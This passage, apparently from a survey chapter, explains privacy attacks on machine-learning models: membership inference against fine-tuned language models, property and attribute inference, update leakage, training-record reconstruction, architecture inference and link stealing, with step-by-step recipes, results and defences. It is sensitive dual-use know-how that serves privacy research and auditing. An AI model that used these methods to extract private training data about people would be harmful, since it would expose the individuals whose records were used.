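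On the new transformers, LT-MIA found 37.5% of members at an FPR of 1% and 17.1% at 0.1%. The second figure is less certain because the researchers set aside 500 of each dataset's 10,000 non-members for testing, so an FPR of 0.1% allows less than one false positive per test.

The whole experiment, including all 70 fine-tuning runs, took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, an attacker who preferred LiRA could fine-tune 64 shadow models for one target in about 27 hours. Texts longer than the experiment's 128 tokens would take more time.

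LT-MIA does worse on texts that the base model was already trained on. Its AUC for Llama-2-7B was 0.781 on Wikipedia articles, probably because many of them were in Llama 2's pretraining data. LT-MIA also requires the model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary, which closed services don't usually provide. Nobody has yet shown that it works on pretraining data.

### An attack that requires no training

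With the public base model as a reference, the attacker can also avoid training anything. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, propose an attack called EZ-MIA, which looks only at the tokens the target gets wrong:

1. Run the text through the target and the base model.
2. Keep only the positions where the target's most probable token is not the actual one.
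3. At each of these positions, subtract the base model's log-probability for the actual token from the target's.
4. Add up the positive differences to get P, and the sizes of the negative ones to get N.
5. Flag the text as a member if P/N is above a threshold.

Suppose the target gets four tokens wrong, and the differences are +0.6, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 (invented numbers). P is 0.9, N is 0.3 and the score is 3. Fine-tuning has mostly made the actual tokens more probable, which suggests that the text was in the training data.

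Wrong predictions are useful because training on a text changes the model's predictions most where they were wrong. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability p, the push toward that token is proportional to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.1 therefore gets a push 18 times as large as one with a probability of 0.95.

On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA found 66.3% of members at an FPR of 1%. Simply subtracting the losses found 5.2%, and the earlier attack that trains a reference model on text generated by the target found 17.5%. Ilić and colleagues later compared EZ-MIA with LT-MIA on the same transformers. EZ-MIA found 23.0% of members, and LT-MIA found 37.5%.

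The fine-tuning method mattered even more than the choice of attack. A developer can adjust all the model's parameters or use LoRA, which leaves them unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. The table shows the share of members that EZ-MIA found at an FPR of 0.1% after fine-tuning on news articles.

| Model | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 33.1% | 0.1% |
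| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 98.1% | 4.3% |

This test had 10,000 non-members, so the rates are based on ten false positives. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, and others might leak more. Still, an auditor who tests a LoRA version of a model shouldn't assume the result applies to a fully fine-tuned version.

EZ-MIA needs the probabilities of individual tokens and a suitable public base model, so it can't be used on a service that returns only text. It also made mistakes on texts of unusual length. In a test on GPT-2 XL, the non-members it wrongly flagged as members averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members overall, and the members it missed were longer than average.

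### Similar texts instead of other models

An attacker who lacks even a base model can compare the target's response to a text with its responses to similar texts. An attack by Mattern and colleagues generates variations of the text and checks whether the target's loss on the original is unusually low. This takes about 101 runs of the target per text, while EZ-MIA takes two model runs.

The image attack by Rita and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same idea. It replaces μ_out and σ_out in offline LiRA's formula with the mean and standard deviation of the target's scaled confidence on similar pictures, called neighbours. This assumes that the target's scaled confidence on a similar non-member is about the same as an OUT model's would be on the original.

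Rita and colleagues also tried replacing the synthetic neighbours with the most similar pictures of the same class from a held-out test set. This worked less well when the set had no close match. A developer can improve the method by testing the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, before it has memorized much. With synthetic neighbours, this raised the share of members found on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 85% at an FPR of 0.1%. An outsider usually has no access to such a copy.

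Rita and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. Text may be harder because a small change can make a sentence much less natural. If a variation replaces "heart attack" with "heart assault", its loss will rise whether or not the model trained on the original. A variation may also match another text in the training set, so the attacker could miss a real member.

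## Inferring other secrets: dataset properties, attributes and reconstructed records

Membership is only one of the secrets that an attacker can infer with shadow models. The same recipe can reveal facts about a whole dataset, a missing field in someone's record, or the record itself:

1. Choose a secret, such as the share of women in the training data.
2. Train shadow models that differ in this secret, and note the right answer for each.
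3. Send the same queries to every shadow model and record the outputs.
4. Train an attack model to predict the secret from the outputs.
5. Send the queries to the target and give its outputs to the attack model.

Changing the secret also changes how many training rows each shadow model supplies for the attack model. In membership inference, the label describes a single record, so each shadow model in Shokri and colleagues' shopping experiment supplied 20,000 labelled rows. When the secret is the share of women, the label describes the whole dataset, so each shadow model supplies only one row. Extra queries make that row longer, but getting more rows requires training more shadow models.

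| Secret | Source of one training row | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the dataset | One shadow model | Queries |
| Data added in an update | One update of a shadow model | Queries before and after the update |
| A whole training record | One shadow model | Usually the parameters |
| Architecture or training settings | One shadow model | Queries |
| Links in a graph | One pair of nodes | Queries |
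| Missing field of a record | One record | Queries, or the parameters in some attacks |

Sharing parts between shadow models, as SHAPOOL does, could greatly reduce the training these attacks need, but Bai and colleagues tested it only on membership inference.

### The share of women in the training data

Property inference, also called distribution inference, targets facts about the training data as a whole. Suppose a company sells a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, and a competitor wants to know whether 30% or 50% of the people in its training data were women. The competitor draws 100 training sets of equal size from auxiliary data, half with 30% women and half with 50%, and trains a shadow model on each. Every shadow model then answers the same 200 queries. The rows might look like this (the numbers are invented):

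| Women in the training data | Query 1 (a woman) | Query 2 (a man) | … | Query 200 (a woman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.71 | … | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.73 | … | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.72 | … | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.70 | … | 0.15 |

Models trained on fewer women give women somewhat different probabilities. A classifier learns this pattern from the 100 rows and is then applied to the target's 200 answers. But the data has more columns than rows, so the classifier can easily pick up a chance difference instead of a real pattern.

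Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, replaced the classifier with a direct comparison. They take one shadow model from each group and check whose prediction vectors are closer to the target's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over all the queries:

D(N‖M) = average over queries x of Σ_c N(x)_c log(N(x)_c / M(x)_c)

N is the shadow model, M is the target, and N(x)_c is the probability that N gives to class c for input x. With 50 shadow models per group, there are 2,500 possible pairs. The attack compares a random 80% of these pairs and combines the results by vote.

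On census data, this attack distinguished a training set with 20% women from one with 50% in 89.8% of cases, where guessing would be right half the time. On a smile detector trained on photographs of celebrities, it was right 89.6% of the time. An earlier attack that trains a classifier, as in the example above, scored 53.4% and 57.6% on these tasks. On 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and property, the new attack also beat one that reads the target's parameters. An attacker with the parameters can also send queries, so this result is better evidence that the parameter-reading attack is weak than that parameters are of little value.

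High accuracy here doesn't necessarily mean that much has leaked. Suri and colleagues convert accuracy into the number of records someone would have to see, drawn at random from the training data, to guess equally well. If ω is the accuracy and the two proportions are 0.2 and 0.5, the number is:

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(0.5 / 0.8)

For an accuracy of 89.8%, n is about 2.1. The attack, with its queries and 100 shadow models, did about as well as guessing from the sex of two random people in the training data. On X-ray images of hands, however, the accuracy was 99.9% and n was about 20.

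Using more shadow models raised accuracy on the census data from 73.0% with 5 per group to 82.5% with 50 and 89.7% with 400. These figures are averages over ten proportions, each compared with 50%.

The type of model also mattered. The next table shows the same average, with 50 shadow models per group, for different combinations of target and shadow model types.

| Target | Random forest shadows | Linear shadows | Two-layer network shadows | Three-layer network shadows |
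|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Linear model | 93.2% | 100.0% | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Two-layer network | 69.7% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Three-layer network | 69.3% | 56.3% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

Mistaking a two-layer network for a three-layer one, or the reverse, did not reduce the attack's accuracy, but linear shadow models were almost useless against either. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the attacker built the shadow models on a pretrained network and the developer had trained the target from scratch. Accuracy fell less when the target returned only the predicted label, without probabilities. The attack was then still right 77.3% of the time on the census data and 77.8% on the photographs.

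Adding noise during training, as differential privacy does, offers little protection because the share of women depends on thousands of records rather than any single one. Suri and colleagues found a simpler defence highly effective. The developer resamples the training data so that the sensitive proportion no longer matches the real one, but must know in advance which proportion to hide.

It is also debatable when property inference counts as an attack. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that the purpose of statistical learning is to capture the properties of a distribution. In practice, the answer depends on whether the owner wanted to keep a particular property private, such as the typical income of its customers.

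### Properties of a language model's fine-tuning data

A language model can write text that resembles its training data, so an attacker may be able to estimate how common a property is in that data by counting how often it appears in the model's output. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, compared this method with shadow models. They attacked models fine-tuned on 6,500 doctor-patient conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% involved female patients.

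The counting attack generated 2,000 texts from each target for each of three prompts and used another language model to label the patient's sex. The shadow-model attack fine-tuned five or six models at each of seven proportions, from 20% to 80%. It then measured how often certain words appeared in each shadow model's texts and trained an attack model to estimate the proportion from these frequencies. This method needs far more text than counting does, about 100,000 samples per prompt.

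The developer can fine-tune such a model on the doctor's replies alone (question-answering mode) or on the whole conversation (chat-completion mode). These are the average errors in percentage points, calculated from the results for the three proportions:

| Base model | Replies only, shadow models | Replies only, counting | Whole conversation, shadow models | Whole conversation, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
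| Llama 1 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Pythia | 13.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

An attacker who always answered 50% would have an average error of 13.3 points. When the models had trained on whole conversations, both attacks easily beat this, and counting did better than shadow models. When they had trained only on the replies, counting did worse than always answering 50%, and shadow models helped on two of the three base models.

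This is probably because patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages. A model fine-tuned only on the replies writes patients' messages much as it did before, when 63% to 68% of the patients it generated were women. Shadow models can correct for this bias and pick up weaker clues, such as how often the word "ovaries" appears.

The correction depends on knowing the base model. Huang and colleagues used Llama 3 shadow models to attack Llama 1 targets trained only on replies. When the true share was 30% or 70%, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, the same as always answering 50%. The wrong base model made little difference for targets trained on whole conversations.

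Resampling the data requires retraining the model, which may not be possible if it is already in use. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, instead give the finished model extra training that rewards texts that move the proportion toward a chosen public value. They report that this defeats both kinds of attack while keeping the model useful. They designed the training to mislead the counting attack, and expect it to weaken the shadow-model attack because word frequencies shift along with the proportion. An auditor should test that expectation with shadow models given the same extra training.

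### What an update added

Developers often update a model with new data instead of retraining it from scratch. An attacker who queries the model before and after an update can compare its outputs. In *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019), the attacker sends the same 100 records both times and subtracts one set of prediction vectors from the other, which gives 1,000 differences for a model with ten classes. If the update added a picture of a ship, the probability of "ship" may rise slightly on many of the 100 records.

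To learn what the differences mean, the attacker trains one shadow model and makes 10,000 updated copies of it, each with a different new record. An update takes only one pass over the new data, so this requires far less computation than training 10,000 models. The attack model then learns to predict the class of the added record from the differences. It was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and 97% of the time on New York location data, where guessing would be right about 29% of the time.

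Salem and colleagues also trained an attack model to reconstruct the added record. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction's average squared error per value was 0.014, less than half that of a random picture from the same class. Larger updates were harder to analyze. When an update added 100 pictures, the attack correctly identified the most common class among them 29% of the time.

The attack on location data still worked when the attacker trained the shadow model on data from Los Angeles instead of New York. Accuracy in inferring the added record's class fell from 97% to 89%, but the reconstruction error rose by about 60%. Using a somewhat smaller shadow network weakened the attacks by less than 2%. All these tests used updates of at most 100 records, all of them new. A real update that mixed thousands of new and old records would probably reveal much less about each one.

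### Reconstructing a training record

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies a much stronger attacker, who has the target model's parameters and training algorithm and knows every training record except one. Such an attacker is unrealistic, but a defence that stops them will also stop weaker ones.

For simple models such as logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record without shadow models. Once training has minimized the total loss, the gradients of each record's loss with respect to the parameters add up to zero. The attacker adds up the gradients for the known records, then solves for the record whose gradient cancels that sum.

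Neural networks have no such formula, so the attacker learns one from examples:

1. Take the known records and add one other record from auxiliary data.
2. Train a shadow model on this set, starting from the same initial parameters as the target.
3. Repeat with thousands of different added records.
4. Train a second network to take a shadow model's parameters and return the record that was added.
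5. Give this network the target's parameters.

Balle and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the reconstruction was closer to the missing picture than any picture the attacker already had. The average squared error was 0.0049 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0291 for the closest known picture, and 0.0089 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.0232. The attack needed about 10,000 shadow models to beat the closest known picture on CIFAR-10 and 8,000 on the digits. The target models were barely overfitted, with gaps between training and test accuracy below 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and below 1 on the digits, although the CIFAR-10 models were only 40% accurate.

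The attack also worked without the parameters when the attacker could see the target's logits on a few hundred pictures. The error rate rose to 0.0110 on the digits and quadrupled to 0.0198 on CIFAR-10. Balle and colleagues call this only marginally worse, which is fair for the digits but not for CIFAR-10.

The attacker needs the target's initial parameters. When these were unknown, the error on the digits rose to 0.0695, three times that of the closest known picture, and even training 5 million shadow models from varied starting points didn't help. A developer who trains from a secret random start is therefore fairly safe from this attack, but one who fine-tunes a public model reveals the starting point. Differential privacy also stopped the attack, even at settings too weak to guarantee much against membership inference.

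Later work has turned to fine-tuned models. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a reconstruction attack that draws a new training set for each shadow model, instead of fixing all but one record. The attack used 2.56 million shadow models per experiment, some trained on just 40 images, and an attacker could hardly train that many networks of ordinary size.

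### Architecture and training settings

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may be able to infer it. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits that differed in architecture, training method and data. Each took about five minutes to train. They kept the accurate ones, combined some into groups that vote together, and used 5,000 of the resulting models, in effect, as shadow models. The attack model learned to predict 12 facts about each shadow model from its answers to 100 queries.

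On 1,000 other classifiers, the attack model was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Some facts were much easier to infer than others:

| Fact | Attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network uses max pooling (a way of shrinking images between layers) | 94.9% | 50.0% |
| Whether the developer used dropout | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| Optimizer | 71.8% | 33.3% |
| Batch size | 50.4% | 33.3% |

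When the model returned only the most likely digit for each query, average accuracy fell to 39.5%. Accurate classifiers nearly always agree on that digit, so it does little to distinguish them. The *least* likely digit was more useful, at 54.4%. Specially designed queries, combined with full probabilities, raised the average to 80.1%, but they don't look like real digits, so a provider could notice them.

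Oh and colleagues also tested targets unlike any of the shadow models. After training only on networks with two or three layers of each type, the attack kept 77% of its advantage over guessing when tested on networks with four. In a small test with 19 ImageNet classifiers from five families, it identified the family 90.4% of the time. Knowing the family could help an attacker choose an architecture for membership inference, but the attack can only identify families it was trained on. *DREAM* (2024) extends the method to targets trained on a different kind of data, such as drawings instead of photographs, by looking for signals that don't depend on the type of data.

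### Links in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network, using information from their neighbors. Linked nodes therefore tend to get similar prediction vectors, and an attacker can use that similarity to infer which nodes are linked. In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, He, Jia and colleagues (2020) first did this without a shadow model, by measuring the distance between two nodes' prediction vectors. The attack had an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer, a network of papers linked by citations.

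The attacker can train a shadow model on another graph whose links are known, and use it to learn which combination of distances and entropies indicates a link. Each pair of nodes provides a training example for the attack, so one shadow model is enough. Using the Cora citation network as the shadow graph raised the AUC on Citeseer only to 0.965. Shadow models made more difference on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset, where the AUC rose from 0.635 to 0.747 with the best shadow graph but fell to 0.514 with the worst. The best shadow graph usually came from the same field as the target, but an attacker who knows none of the target's links can't check which graph works best.

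These results also overstate how many links an attacker could identify with confidence, because He and colleagues tested equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. When they used clustering to set a threshold on Citeseer, precision was 79% and recall 99%, which implies that the attack wrongly flagged about 27% of unlinked pairs as linked. If only one pair in 1,000 were linked, about one in 270 flagged pairs would be correct.

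*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extends these attacks to models that can classify nodes added after training. It finds that even when the attacker knows nothing about the graph's structure, prediction vectors reveal links, including surprising ones that ordinary link prediction misses.

### Attribute inference and the population objection

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of someone's record and wants the missing field, such as their ethnicity. Yeom and colleagues proposed completing the record with each possible value and running a membership attack on each version. Among the versions that the attack flags as members, the attacker picks the one with the most common value. The attacker can use shadow models to train the membership attack.

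The main objection is that a correct guess may not depend on whether the person's record was in the training data. As in the earlier example of the genetic disease, a model that has learned a real correlation helps an attacker guess the missing field for everyone the correlation applies to, including people whose records the developer never had.

Researchers can check for this by comparing the attack with imputation, which predicts the missing field from the known ones without using the target, and by running the attack on non-members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack is correct for 70% of members and 69% of non-members, and imputation is correct for 60% of both. Using the target then raises the attacker's accuracy on members by ten percentage points, but only one of those points comes from their being in the training data.

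Skipping these checks can lead to the wrong conclusion. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin was vulnerable to such an attack. According to *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), they misjudged the risk because they didn't recognize that their own attack results for patients outside the training data were the better baseline.

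Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, gave imputation and the attacks the same auxiliary data. They had each method pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic and measured the share of correct picks:

| Records the attacker has | Imputation | Best attack using queries | Best attack using parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
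| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 records, access to the target model added almost nothing. With 50, access to the model's parameters doubled the share of correct picks. But the attacks generally worked equally well on people outside the training data, so the attacker mostly learned about the population. Jayaraman and Evans argue that this is still a privacy risk, because it lets someone infer sensitive facts about individuals. Differential privacy doesn't prevent it, just as it doesn't prevent property inference.

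Recent studies still differ on the right baseline. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) separates ideal imputation, which uses data matching the training set, from practical imputation, which uses data from a somewhat different population. In some highly vulnerable groups, attacks that used the target model beat practical imputation, and the paper counts this as leakage even where ideal imputation does as well as the attacks. That is reasonable for judging whether releasing the model helps a real attacker, but it doesn't show that the model leaked anyone's record. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), which tests synthetic data rather than a model, gives the baseline an auxiliary dataset that the attacker doesn't have. This test is stricter because an attack has to beat a well-informed guess before its success counts as a leak.
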